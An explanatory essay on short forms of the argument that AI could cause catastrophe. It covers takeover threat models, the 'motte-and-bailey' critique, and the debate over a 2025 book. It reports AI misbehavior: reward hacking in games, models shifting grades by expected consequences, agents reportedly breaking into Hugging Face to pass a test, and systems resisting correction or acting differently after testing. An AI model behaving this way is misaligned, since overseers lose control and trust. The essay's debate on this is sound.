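# Short Versions of the Argument That AI Could Cause a Catastrophe

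## The long argument and its short forms

The case for AI catastrophe is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future, together with the reasons people give for believing it. Written out in full, those reasons fill books, but most people encounter them as a sentence or two in an open letter, a headline or an argument over dinner. The running example here will be one such sentence: "Companies are building minds smarter than us, and nobody knows how to steer them."

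The writer of a one-sentence version of the argument has to choose which dozen or so words to keep, and the listener has to work out how far it should change their mind. Both can do this better if they know the full argument, and neither has to accept its conclusion. A sceptic who wants to attack the argument fairly needs to know what the short version stands for as much as a campaigner does.

From here on, a *short case* is any version of the argument that takes from one sentence to about a page. The *long argument* is the same argument with every premise stated and defended. A *hidden premise* is one that the conclusion needs but the speaker leaves out. Short cases leave out a lot. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote *Deadly by Default* as an introduction for readers at the level of "a smart high-schooler",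 and it is 8,000 words long.

### What the words mean

*Catastrophe* here means an outcome at least as bad as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. *Disempowerment* means that humans survive but no longer decide what happens to them. *Extinction*, where nobody survives, is the worst form. (Much of the literature says "existential risk", or "x-risk", for roughly this territory.)

*Loss of control* is a different sort of term because it names a step on the way to an outcome, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Official texts differ on the details. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a fairly strict definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, counting only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Even a permanent loss of control need not lead to extinction. It could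 instead lead to a dystopia, or to a world in which humanity no longer matters.

*Superintelligence* means AI that is better than the best humans at almost all tasks that matter for power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long report from Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition and reserves the word for a system that beats large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything. To illustrate the scale, it gives the example of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A system that is superhuman in only one field, like the protein-folding program AlphaFold, doesn't count. The report also says that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence. It matters which definition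 a speaker has in mind, because a machine slightly smarter than the smartest person is much less frightening than one that outperforms a whole research field.

A system is *goal-directed* if it chooses actions because they bring about some outcome, and does so across many situations. It needn't be conscious or have consistent preferences; humans are goal-directed in this sense, though their preferences often conflict. Goal-directedness is also a matter of degree, and a thermostat has very little of it.

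*Misalignment* means that a system's goals or behavior differ from what its makers intended. The term doesn't imply malice. Philosophers still explain the problem with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for.

### Grace's outline

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) contains one of the clearest statements of the long argument. Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had many conversations with people who worry about AI, then set out what she took to be the basic case in order to criticize it. In plain words, the case is that superhuman AI systems would tend to have goals, the goals would tend to be bad for us, and the systems would tend to get their way.

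A later version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, states two assumptions that come before any of that. The first is that humanity will at some point build AI at least as capable as any human at nearly every task, and substantially better at some. The second is that nobody makes any special effort to prevent disaster. This second assumption describes what happens by default, so that someone can decide whether the special effort is worth making. People often misread it as a prediction, but Grace and her co-authors say outright that they don't mean such efforts are unlikely.

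*Superhuman AI would tend to have goals.* People will pay for a system that can pursue an objective unsupervised, because a system without goals still needs a person to decide what to do next. Training may also make systems pursue goals without anyone intending it, if pursuing goals is a good way to do hard tasks. A more theoretical reason is that an agent with conflicting preferences does worse by its own standards, so a system that is already somewhat goal-directed has a reason to make its preferences more consistent and become more goal-directed.

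*The goals would tend to be bad for us.* Nobody has a usable description of what humans want, and nobody has a procedure for putting such a description into a machine. Developers reward behavior that looks right during training, and more than one goal can produce that behavior. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of these arguments by three philosophers, describe two ways this goes wrong in practice:

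- The reward can miss the point. Developers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer the boat in circles, picking up points and ignoring the race.
- The reward can be fine and the lesson still come out wrong. Researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to collect shields, and it kept on collecting them in places where there were no monsters.

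Neither of these hurt anybody. The argument that a silly goal could become deadly relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Money, computing power and not being switched off would help a system whose goal is to cure cancer or one whose goal is to prove theorems. Bales and colleagues point out that the theorem-prover could use money to hire research assistants. So a very capable system might compete with humans for resources and resist correction, whatever its goal. Grace gives an example closer to ordinary business, an AI whose sole objective is to maximize a company's revenue. It could be very useful to its owner for a while, until it had gathered enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm everyone else.

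*Such systems would tend to get their way.* Grace allows for a fast route and a slow one. On the fast route, an AI designs powerful technology or improves its own intelligence in a rapid cycle, then removes the humans who might interfere. On the slow route, AI systems accumulate money and influence over years because they are better than people at getting them. Bales and colleagues add two possible sources of power besides intelligence. Software is easy to copy, so there could be an enormous number of these systems, and people may hand over decisions because the machines make them well. They also explain why anyone would release a system this dangerous. Companies and governments race each other, some people won't believe the warnings, and a system might behave well throughout testing and badly afterwards.

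Every step of the argument faces objections, some of them serious, and Grace's essay is mostly a list of them. She concluded that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern", but she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. The AI Impacts page calls the argument "suggestive but not watertight". Bales and colleagues report little consensus on the odds and advise reading these arguments as attempts to establish plausibility rather than proof. So the people who have written out the long argument most carefully claim less for it than many of those who shorten it.

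Hers is also only one version of the argument. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several others. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI is likely to end in loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures. Anthony Aguirre attributes the danger to the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The order and number of premises differ between versions, so a short version isn't necessarily flawed because it skips another version's second premise.

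Grace's own versions of this argument keep its structure but lose their hedges as they get shorter. In 2022, any given superhuman system was "likely" to be goal-directed, and its preferred outcomes would "probably" be about as bad as an empty universe. In AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 list that she wrote with Nathan Young, the argument takes four lines, and humans "will" build agents and "won't" work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. The shortest version, on a slide in *Will AI end everything?* that Grace labels a first pass, is that there will be very smart AI, it will have goals, the goals will be bad, and therefore the future is bad. I wouldn't read anything sinister into this, since a slide has limited room and the speaker can put the hedges back aloud, but no speaker is there to do that when strangers repeat the short version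 to each other.

### Older than the field

The short form of the argument is much older than the long one. In George Eliot's *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), the narrator sees a Bank of England machine sorting good coins from bad and wonders whether machines will "transcend and finally supersede us". *George Eliot among the Machines* (2024) notes that this narrator is fictional, so his worry shouldn't be attributed to Eliot herself. His friend Trost tells him that machines depend on people to build and tend them. The narrator replies that better machines will need less tending, that they may come to repair and reproduce themselves, and that natural selection will then push humans out. When Trost asks whose premises these are, the narrator answers that "nobody really holds them".

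Alan Turing made the argument in about 1951 on a BBC radio programme, in a talk that survives as *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*. He suggested that thinking machines would soon surpass us, that they wouldn't die, and that they could become more intelligent by talking to each other. He therefore thought we should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way described in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

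Neither Eliot nor Turing needed the step about bad goals. Eliot's narrator imagines machines with no inner life that win because they are fitter, and Turing's passage goes straight from machines outstripping us to our losing control. They couldn't have drawn on the boat and the shields either. But an early hunch can be right for simple reasons. Someone who guessed in 1500 that people would one day fly was right without knowing any aerodynamics. So the modern argument isn't wrong just because, as doubters sometimes argue, a fear older than the computer can't owe much to knowledge of computers. Eliot and Turing could work out that machines *might* displace us, but judging how probable that is requires looking at how people actually build the machines.

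### Ways of being short

People shorten the argument in roughly six ways. The *bare sentence*, like the running example, gives only a premise or two, or just the conclusion. The *comparison* uses a case that the listener already accepts. In what AI Impacts' list calls the second species argument, humans dominate other animals because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities, so a new "species" with better abilities would dominate humans. Other people ask the listener to imagine that aliens are on their way.

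A *thought experiment* describes what an imaginary machine would do if it followed its logic to the end. In the famous one, the machine's goal is to make paperclips. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a mild version in 2021, in which the future is a compromise between the AI's paperclips and human flourishing that gets worse for humans as the AI becomes more competent.

The *appeal to experts* gives reasons for trusting somebody's opinion of AI, unlike *object-level* arguments, which give reasons about AI itself. The best-known appeal to experts is the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk, with its long list of signatures. The *appeal to model misbehavior* is based on something an existing system has done. The circling boat is an old and harmless example, and the ones people cite now mostly involve language models. The *official formula* is the wording that governments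 and international panels settle on, such as the definition of loss of control given above.

### The two halves of the running example

AI companies largely support the half of the argument that sounds alarmist, "Companies are building minds smarter than us." Genewein and colleagues, who work at one of them, describe human-level AI as a next-decade target for many of the largest AI organizations. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) writes on behalf of Microsoft's AI division that the industry has passed an inflection point on the way to superintelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the system his company, Anthropic, is trying to build as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". Opponents agree about the aim, and one signatory of an October 2025 call to stop superintelligence research wrote in Asia Times that the leading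 companies have the stated goal of building AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

But this is still only an aim, and "are building" blurs that a little. Genewein and colleagues themselves allow that progress under the current approach may hit its limits by the end of the decade. The word "minds" may also lead listeners to argue about consciousness. Bales and colleagues are explicit that the argument doesn't assume consciousness or humanlike desires, only systems that are very good at things useful for gaining power.

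"Nobody knows how to steer them" is harder to assess. *Deadly by Default* supports the claim by arguing that programmers never type in "give honest answers". Instead, developers run tests, keep the systems that pass, and learn very little about what else those systems might do. This is fair but incomplete, because developers do have methods that partly work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls training on human feedback an effective way to teach models beneficial behavior, but warns that pushing too hard for human approval can make models deceptive or sycophantic, and that no current safeguard reliably prevents harm in every context. The claim could mean that nobody knows how to steer today's systems reliably, which is well supported, or that nobody can steer them at all, which is false. "Them" also refers to minds that don't exist yet, and much of the disagreement between the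 two sides is about how far the evidence from today's models applies to those minds.

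## Deciding how strong a claim to make

The running example, "Companies are building minds smarter than us, and nobody knows how to steer them", gives two premises but no conclusion. The conclusion could be "so this might go badly" or "so we are all going to die", and if the speaker doesn't choose one, the listener will. The conclusion determines how much the speaker has to prove, so it makes sense to choose it before choosing an argument.

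Endings of the argument differ in how probable the speaker thinks the bad outcome is, how bad it is, and what has to happen first. A speaker can change any one of these without changing the others.

### Might, probably, will

"So they might take the world out of our hands" is easy to defend, because the listener only has to have no good reason for ruling the outcome out. "So they probably will" is much harder to defend, because the speaker has to show that all the ways of avoiding trouble, taken together, are more likely to fail than to work. To defend "So they will", the speaker has to rule out nearly every way of avoiding trouble, including developers finding better methods in time, governments stepping in, and the systems turning out to have weak goals or goals we could live with.

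People who worry about AI are spread all along this scale. Scott Alexander reviewed the best-known recent book on the subject on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and put his own probability of disaster below 25 percent. He wrote that most people in AI safety, including him, think there is some chance of catastrophe, "5 or 15 or 30 percent", and guessed that the figure at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is around 95 to 99 percent. All of them could sincerely make the claim in the running example.

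The word "doom" can leave the strength of a claim unclear. In the comments under *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a forum post about the George Eliot chapter, a sceptic and one of his critics argued at length before it became clear that by "belief in AI doom" the sceptic meant thinking it more likely than not. The critic had been defending a probability above 5 percent, and agreed that nobody should go above 50 percent based on arguments a Victorian could have followed. Giving even a rough number near the start would have prevented most of the argument.

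### Disempowerment or extinction

"So they'll end up in charge" needs less support than "so they'll kill everyone". To argue for extinction, the speaker also has to explain why AIs that had taken over wouldn't leave some of us alive, either out of slight concern for us or because it would take very few of their resources. In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov thinks that if AIs care about humanity just enough to preserve it in some form, many of the usual arguments for extinction become equally convincing arguments for disempowerment. He concludes that the reply "but they'd probably keep us around" misses the point, provided that losing control of the future is about as serious a problem as extinction.

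It is easier to show that AI could disempower humanity than that it could cause extinction, but harder to show that disempowerment matters. Nesov notes that some people take "disempowerment" as a euphemism for extinction, while others imagine a fairly pleasant future. Many people already feel that they have no say in how the world goes, and don't mind. Nesov advises people who campaign against AI killing everyone to keep to extinction, because some people don't think disempowerment is bad, and some doubt that even a good future could avoid it.

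This reason is about clarity and doesn't make extinction any more probable. A writer who thinks extinction is unlikely and disempowerment likely should argue for disempowerment and explain in a sentence why it's bad. Alexander does this by comparing humanity to the kings and nobles who gradually faded into the background in the modern era. The comparison is vivid, but many listeners will think the world got better when that happened.

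### With present techniques, or whatever we do

The third scale is about conditions. Compare these endings:

- If companies build such minds with the methods they have now, it will go badly.
- If anyone ever builds such minds, it will go badly.
- It will go badly.

The first conclusion covers only systems built with current methods, and it leaves open whether anyone will build them, when, and whether the methods will have improved by then. The second covers systems built with any method, and the third adds a forecast that somebody will build them. "Nobody knows how to steer them" is about the present, so it supports the first conclusion well. To reach the second, the speaker needs to add something like "and nobody will work it out in time", which is a much bigger claim and harder to check.

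People often change their minds on this scale without noticing. The sceptic in the Eliot thread thought that such an old fear can't owe much to technical facts about modern AI. Garrett Baker, another commenter, replied by separating how likely disaster is if human-level AI arrives soon from how likely it is to arrive soon. General reasoning could have made the first estimate high all along, while people had raised the second after watching test scores climb. That raises the unconditional estimate of disaster, even though nobody has learned anything new about the dangers of AI itself. The sceptic disagreed, arguing that if you always expected such AI eventually, its coming sooner shouldn't frighten you more unless the quick route is also riskier. But it often would be, if only because having less time to prepare is itself a risk.

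### The charge of motte-and-bailey

Critics of short cases about AI often complain that speakers move along these scales when it suits them. This is called a motte-and-bailey, a term the philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined in a 2005 paper attacking postmodernist writing. A motte-and-bailey castle had a stone tower on a mound, the motte, and an enclosed yard below it, the bailey. People wanted to live in the bailey, which was pleasant but hard to defend. When attackers came, they retreated to the motte, which was dark and damp but very hard to capture, and they came back down when the attackers gave up. Shackel thought his targets made exciting claims, retreated to near-truisms when anyone objected, and returned to the exciting claims once the critic had left.

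Retreating to a weaker claim under criticism is objectionable only if the person later returns to the stronger one. Someone who stays with the weaker claim has conceded the point, as the critic asked.

In the same thread, one commenter found the simple argument about AI, "building minds vastly smarter than our own seems dangerous", pretty compelling by itself, and said that no technical fact about current systems had moved them more. They compared studying today's models to predict whether a vastly smarter system will care about us to studying beetle neurons to predict whether a modern government will. The sceptic replied that this was a motte-and-bailey, which mixes an easily defended claim with a much stronger one. He granted that advanced AI *could* be dangerous, as he would for alien visitors, large-scale human cloning or advanced genetic engineering, because that claim needs little evidence.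 But he argued that the claim that disaster is *likely* needs much stronger evidence, which the simple argument doesn't supply.

The commenter answered with the example of a flood. If someone warns you that one is coming, you care much more about how sure they are of the water's direction and the shape of the land than about how well they understand hydrodynamics.

The sceptic was right that "seems dangerous" doesn't establish "probably fatal". The flood comparison supports this, since the person giving the warning still has to know something about where the water is going. But the sceptic was wrong to accuse this commenter of defending "dangerous" and then going back to "doomed". The commenter had said that the simple argument was compelling as an argument for danger, and that other arguments justified greater and more confident concern.

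### The title of one book

When others in the thread pressed the sceptic to say whom he was criticizing, he pointed to the announcement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. They want governments to ban the race to superintelligence worldwide. In the announcement they predict that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They don't hedge the prediction beyond that condition, and the title leaves out the part about techniques and understanding.

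Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research and once worked with the authors, thought the first two parts of the book were the best available explanation of misalignment for a general audience, and he recommends it to lay readers. His big disagreement is about the condition, which he says the authors often include but also frequently leave out when they state or imply the title's claim. He has a good deal of sympathy for the claim with the condition, but he objects to switching between the two versions.

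He then tried to rebuild the missing step in two ways, both starting from the claim that if someone built superintelligence with current techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die.

On the first reconstruction, the authors add that superintelligence will in fact arrive in a world much like today's. That could happen because it arrives very soon, or because the weaker AI systems before it change hardly anything. Shlegeris once thought this was their argument, and made it himself. He no longer thinks it is theirs, because they don't take a position on when superintelligence will arrive and don't want to argue that the earlier systems will be unimportant.

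On the second, they accept that by then, perhaps decades from now, fairly powerful AI may have been around for a while and researchers may have much more practice at getting AI systems to do things. They then have to add that none of these differences will change the outcome. Shlegeris thinks that they need this claim, that the book contains almost nothing to support it, and that it's false because there will be many chances to reduce the risk before superintelligence arrives.

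William MacAskill, a philosopher and a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, made a related objection, that the book skips what he sees as the crucial period, when AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. He would ask whether humans can align or control a system slightly below human level, then whether humans and that system together can align the next one, and so on, rather than whether humans can align a superintelligence. He puts the chance of an AI takeover between 1 and 10 percent, depending on the definition, and would not have minded a book arguing that the risk is worryingly high. He objected to the claims that the outcome is close to settled and that only a global halt can make a real difference.

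Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, replied at length, in effect defending the step that Shlegeris said was missing. He pointed out that AI already stalls for a while at about human level in the disaster story in the middle of the book, so the argument can't depend on a sudden leap. He then described a ruler who says that his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army eventually becomes big enough anyway, and the ruler can't learn much about a general who could succeed by testing one who couldn't. Bensinger thinks gradual progress improves our chances about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

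The comparison to a general is a good reply to anyone who thinks that gradual progress makes us safe, but it isn't enough to support the book's title. Most generals who command enough soldiers for a coup never attempt one, and the comparison doesn't show whether AI systems will be like those generals or like the others. For that, Bensinger relies on a separate argument, that training leaves a system with a mess of conflicting drives which happen to produce good behavior in the situations its developers tested. The two sides disagree about whether this is nearly certain or only quite possible. When MacAskill challenged the strong claim, Bensinger did at least argue for it instead of retreating to the weaker one.

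### The case for bluntness

Writers with strong views have a reason not to soften them. In a 2025 post on courage in speaking about AI danger, Soares urged people who think the danger is extreme to say so plainly and without embarrassment, because listeners take their cue from the speaker. If you sound embarrassed when you mention the end of the world, they won't take it seriously.

When Scott Alexander was giving out grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it over better-connected groups, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". According to Astral Codex Ten, MIRI thinks the public is sick of carefully tested, mealy-mouthed messages, while the moderates think caution preserves their access to universities, industry and government. Alexander observes that each side says what it honestly believes and also thinks its own message is the better publicity.

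There is some evidence that bluntness can backfire, but it is a single anecdote. MacAskill once tried to persuade someone to start donating to AI safety. This person took AI takeover seriously and could have doubled the philanthropic money going to the field. The conversation failed because the person took "AI safety" to mean "stop AI development", and thought that was a dumb idea that would never happen. MacAskill guesses that an article Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* contributed a lot to this impression. He also worries that readers may decide a long international ban is hopeless and give up on the problem. But he adds that this would not justify misleading anyone about one's views.

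The case for bluntness in a short argument supports stating your claim as strongly as you believe it. It doesn't justify writing "everyone dies" because the phrase fits on a poster when you think the chance is 15 percent. It equally supports a blunt "probably not, but the odds are far too high".

### When the charge fails

The most common mistake in accusing people of motte-and-bailey is to take the strong claim from one person and the weak claim from another. Shlegeris and Yudkowsky hold different views, so Shlegeris isn't retreating when he states his own. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer people who say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. They complain that the other side has no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unifies it. That's a fair complaint about how hard the debate is to follow, but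 without a standard argument, a critic has to name a person who made both claims before accusing anyone of switching between them.

Joint statements make this even less clear, because people who believe very different things can sign the same sentence. The 2023 statement on extinction risk puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Bruce Schneier (2023), who writes about computer security, explains that he signed it although he does not think that AI could cause human extinction. He read it as placing AI among risks that deserve serious attention but not panic, and he was surprised by the headlines, including a *New York Times* report that industry leaders warned of a "risk of extinction". His reading was sincere, but the headlines were understandable because the sentence he signed included the word "extinction". Readers can safely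 conclude from the signatures that all of the signatories think AI deserves attention on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, but not much more.

The charge also fails when the weaker claim is enough to justify what the speaker wants done. Bensinger, for example, finds it hard to be more than 90 percent confident in the hopeful story, which leaves at least a one in ten chance of ruin. You would keep your family off a plane with those odds of crashing, and if it was the only plane out of a war zone, you would loudly demand another. After talking with Shlegeris, Bensinger listed what he hoped the two of them and MacAskill agreed on, such as that a slowdown would be good in principle and that governments should monitor computing power. He said this mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or much worse. Shlegeris agreed that such weaker claims mattered most for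 decisions, but objected that the authors had put the stronger one at the center.

But policies also vary in strength. A 10 percent risk may well justify monitoring, outside tests and the ability to slow down. Whether it justifies an immediate worldwide ban depends on the ban's downsides and whether it would work, and MacAskill thinks a badly implemented ban could do harm by letting laggards catch up with the leaders. He says someone could consistently believe both that the risk is 10 percent and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he doesn't know anybody who does. So "even a small chance is too much" can hide a second switch, in which the speaker cites a modest probability, which justifies modest measures, and then asks for drastic ones.

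People don't automatically act on a 10 percent chance of disaster. Alexander lists other alarming predictions that would change everything if they were true, including falling sperm counts, collapsing birth rates and dying bees. Most of us shrug at these and wait for better evidence. Waiting can be right. Governments that took overpopulation seriously forcibly sterilized millions of people to prevent a disaster that didn't come. But it can also be badly wrong, as it was in the weeks when COVID was still confined to China. Alexander doesn't think there is a knockdown one-sentence reason to treat AI differently, but he does think a superintelligence is the sort of problem to deal with beforehand, because afterwards it could outmaneuver us. A short argument that relies on a small probability needs at least a clause giving a reason like this.

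Shlegeris suggests a weaker conclusion that avoids much of this: it is unclear whether we'll survive, extinction would be so bad that AI developers should have to show that its probability is extremely low, and they aren't on track to show it. The running example would become, "Companies are building minds smarter than us, nobody knows how to steer them, and they should have to prove that they can before they go any further." A speaker can defend this without forecasting anything, and it includes a specific demand. Listeners do have to accept that the burden of proof is on the companies, but that's easier to argue over dinner than the probability of extinction.

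### Sceptics can do it too

The same test applies to sceptics. "Nobody has proved that AI will kill us" is easy to defend, since hardly anybody outside MIRI claims near-certainty. A sceptic who defends that claim and then goes back to saying "so we needn't do anything" has swapped a weak claim for a much stronger one. To support the stronger claim, the sceptic would have to argue that the risk is tiny or that the available measures would do more harm than good.

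Alexander thinks the reasonable sceptical argument is that several uncertain delays add up. It takes time to build such an AI, more time for it to spread through the economy, and more again for it to overcome the advantages humans start with, so perhaps the danger is a century away and we'll be better prepared. But he can't find sensible numbers that leave less than a 5 to 10 percent chance of the full nightmare within the next decade. That's his judgment rather than a calculation he sets out, and a sceptic could offer better numbers. He thinks the arguments that use no numbers are worse, such as that some past prediction of disaster failed, or that the *real* danger is something else, like misuse of AI or powerful tech billionaires, when both dangers could be real.

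*Levels of Doom* gives an example from each side. A person worried about extinction argues about "existential risk", which also includes disempowerment and is easier to defend. A successionist, who hopes for superintelligence for its own sake even if it displaces humans, talks about the abundance and stability it would bring. Telling the successionist that extinction would be bad won't persuade them, because they think extinction is unlikely and in any case beside the point.

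It's just as easy to accuse a sceptic unfairly, since someone can dispute that doom is near-certain without claiming that we're safe. Bensinger first read MacAskill's review as more or less a call for governments to sit back and let the race happen. MacAskill replied that he thought nothing of the kind, that the situation was crazy, and that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. Shlegeris said that people at MIRI often make this mistake. When somebody says that an argument for disaster fails to deal with some consideration, people at MIRI hear a promise that the consideration will make everything fine.

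### Spotting the shift

A reader can check whether a text shifts between a stronger and a weaker claim by comparing the author's strongest statement of the conclusion, usually in the title, headline or last line, with the claim the author defends when answering an objection. The comparison is easier if the reader writes out both with their probability, outcome and conditions, adding "certainly" where the author gave no hedge and "whatever we do" where the author gave no condition. If the two match, there is no shift, however extreme the claim is. If they differ, the reader can look for an argument that goes from the weaker claim to the stronger one, and then see which of the two the author's recommendations depend on.

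Suppose someone expands the running example like this: "Companies are building minds smarter than us, and nobody knows how to steer them. They are going to kill us all. Of course no one can be sure, but would you board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing? We have to stop them before they kill our children." In the second sentence, the speaker predicts extinction with certainty and without conditions. The third sentence is about a one in ten chance, and it's the only claim the speaker gives any reason to act on. In the last sentence, the speaker is certain again without having given any support for the change. Changing "they are going to kill us all" to "they could kill us all", and "before they kill our children" to "until they can show it's safe", removes the inconsistency and makes the text one word shorter.

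## Finding the premises a short sentence leaves unsaid

To judge a short argument, you have to put back the premises the speaker left out. A fairly mechanical way to do this is to try to describe a world where everything the speaker said is true but the conclusion is false. If you can, you work out which fact is supposed to rule that world out and add it as a premise. You then repeat the process with the longer list until you can think of no such worlds, or only silly ones.

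Unstated premises are easiest to see in a small example, like "That dog is off its lead, so somebody's going to get bitten." The dog might adore strangers, so the speaker must be assuming that it bites. The park might be empty, so the speaker is also assuming that there are people about. The owner might call the dog back, so the speaker is assuming that the owner won't manage to. The argument needs four premises, and the sentence states only one. The first unstated premise to question is probably the dog's temperament.

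The fairest premise to add is the weakest one that supports the conclusion. "This dog sometimes bites strangers" is enough, and "this dog attacks everyone it meets" would give the speaker a claim they don't need. It also helps to describe each world in some detail, because "maybe it'll be fine" doesn't show which premise is missing. In her list of objections to the long argument, Grace follows almost every objection with a description of what the world might look like if that objection is right. Several of the worlds below are hers.

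Now take the running example and give it the blunt conclusion "so humans will lose control of their future for good", since gaps are easier to see under a strong conclusion. A speaker who only wants to say "might" needs the same premises, but only has to show that they could well all be true together. (How the doubts about each premise add up is a separate problem.)

### The companies succeed

The companies could spend a fortune, run into a limit around 2030 and settle for selling very good assistants. It would still be true that they had been building minds smarter than us, just as someone can be building a house that never gets finished. So the speaker also needs the premise that somebody will succeed in building such a mind.

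The main reason to believe that someone will build superhuman AI is that rich companies are trying hard and progress hasn't stopped. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the reviewer insists that the companies aren't bluffing, but guesses that current projects will produce AI that is superhuman in some respects and far from superhuman in general. On this view the book's title is true, but nobody will build the AI it warns about.

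One older objection is that present methods can't plan. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in an early post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that language models could describe plans but couldn't develop detailed ones and carry them out. GPT-4 was the leading model at the time. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They found many problems with the claim, including that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that Google released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. This evidence weakens the objection, though it leaves open how far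 present methods will go.

### Being smarter brings power

In the second world, the machines are better than every human at mathematics and physics, but nobody puts them in charge of anything, and they have about as much influence as mathematicians and physicists do. To exclude this world, the speaker needs "smarter" to mean "more able to get power".

Grace objects to this premise because she thinks human power doesn't come from individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks sent from across the oceans because he lives among millions of people who share what they and their ancestors worked out. Intelligence doesn't count for that much within one society either. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500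 a year more than average, which benefits them but doesn't let them take over the world. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it, so we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to outbuild a whole society.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise attribute human power to the use of tools, and they think the word "superintelligence" conflates capability with power. Ball's version starts from the board game Go, which machines play better than any human. Go players can see the whole board and the rules never change, but neither is true in life, so a brilliant machine would still lack most of the information it needed. He borrows this from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather all the scattered knowledge an economy depends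 on.

The reviewer in The Argument answers from experience as a parent. Small children will lie to one parent about what the other said, not realizing that parents can text each other. They are amazed when an adult works out what happened to the missing superglue by looking at the floor and the five-year-old's hands. The reviewer thinks that if anything had that sort of advantage over adults, we had better hope it was friendly.

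But parents' advantage over their children doesn't come from raw intelligence alone. They also know more about the world and can coordinate by phone, which is Grace's point. She doesn't think her objection defeats the premise, though, because her best guess is that AI systems will be better than we are at absorbing human knowledge and at working together. So the objection refutes "they'll be cleverer, therefore they'll be more powerful", but not the claim that machines will be more powerful if they have read nearly everything and can cooperate in huge numbers.

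A speaker can also make this premise true by definition if "smarter" means superintelligent in the sense given at the start. But then the first premise is harder to defend, because the companies have to build something that excels at persuasion and strategy as well as exams.

### They have goals of their own

The third world has immensely capable machines with no goals of their own. People ask them how to cure a disease, and they answer and stop. According to the reviewer in The Argument, most of the intelligent disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about this possibility. Most doubters expect us to build a much better ChatGPT, rather than a hostile machine that we then outwit. The reviewer counts "superintelligence will come with long-term goals" as one of two premises that the book relies on and barely defends.

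Changing Lanes' *Book Review* goes further and calls the gap fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine training a robotaxi to get from city hall to the airport. A taxi trained to follow a list of turns works in Toronto but fails in Los Angeles. To work anywhere, it has to build a map of the streets and plan a route, and they think this kind of general skill develops into something like wanting. The reviewer replies that the taxi finds a way around a closed road, just as a chess program defends its queen, because its design produces that output from that input. The chess program has no wants to protect from its programmers, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain what would make the taxi different.

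This is a good objection to the claim that a capable AI *must* want things, which the book's title depends on. Someone making a more modest argument only needs to observe that companies are trying to build AI that acts independently, because they want to employ it. Grace agrees that AI with goals is worth money, but thinks the incentive to build it stops well short of fanatical AI. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in ways nobody foresaw. She imagines AI systems that make strategic plans for Walmart and forecast its sales, but never consider manipulating everyone's brains with nanotechnology, because that isn't how something whose job is running Walmart behaves.

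The evidence has changed a little since the book came out. In a preface to a repost of the Changing Lanes review, the reviewer describes an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. On identical transcripts, the models gave a positive judgment about 74 percent of the time when the instructions said a negative one would get the transcript's author "punished", and 3 percent of the time when they said a positive one would. The reviewer concluded that the models were acting on the consequences they expected, and called this a gesture toward a goal, though not yet a goal. That seems about right, since a soft-hearted human examiner might do the same without having a plan for the next ten years. A reader of the review saw a clearer case of wanting something in the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 to pass a test.

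### The steering is off by enough to matter

In the fourth world, the machines do have goals and developers can't set them exactly, but the error is small. The machines' goals differ from yours about as much as your neighbor's do.

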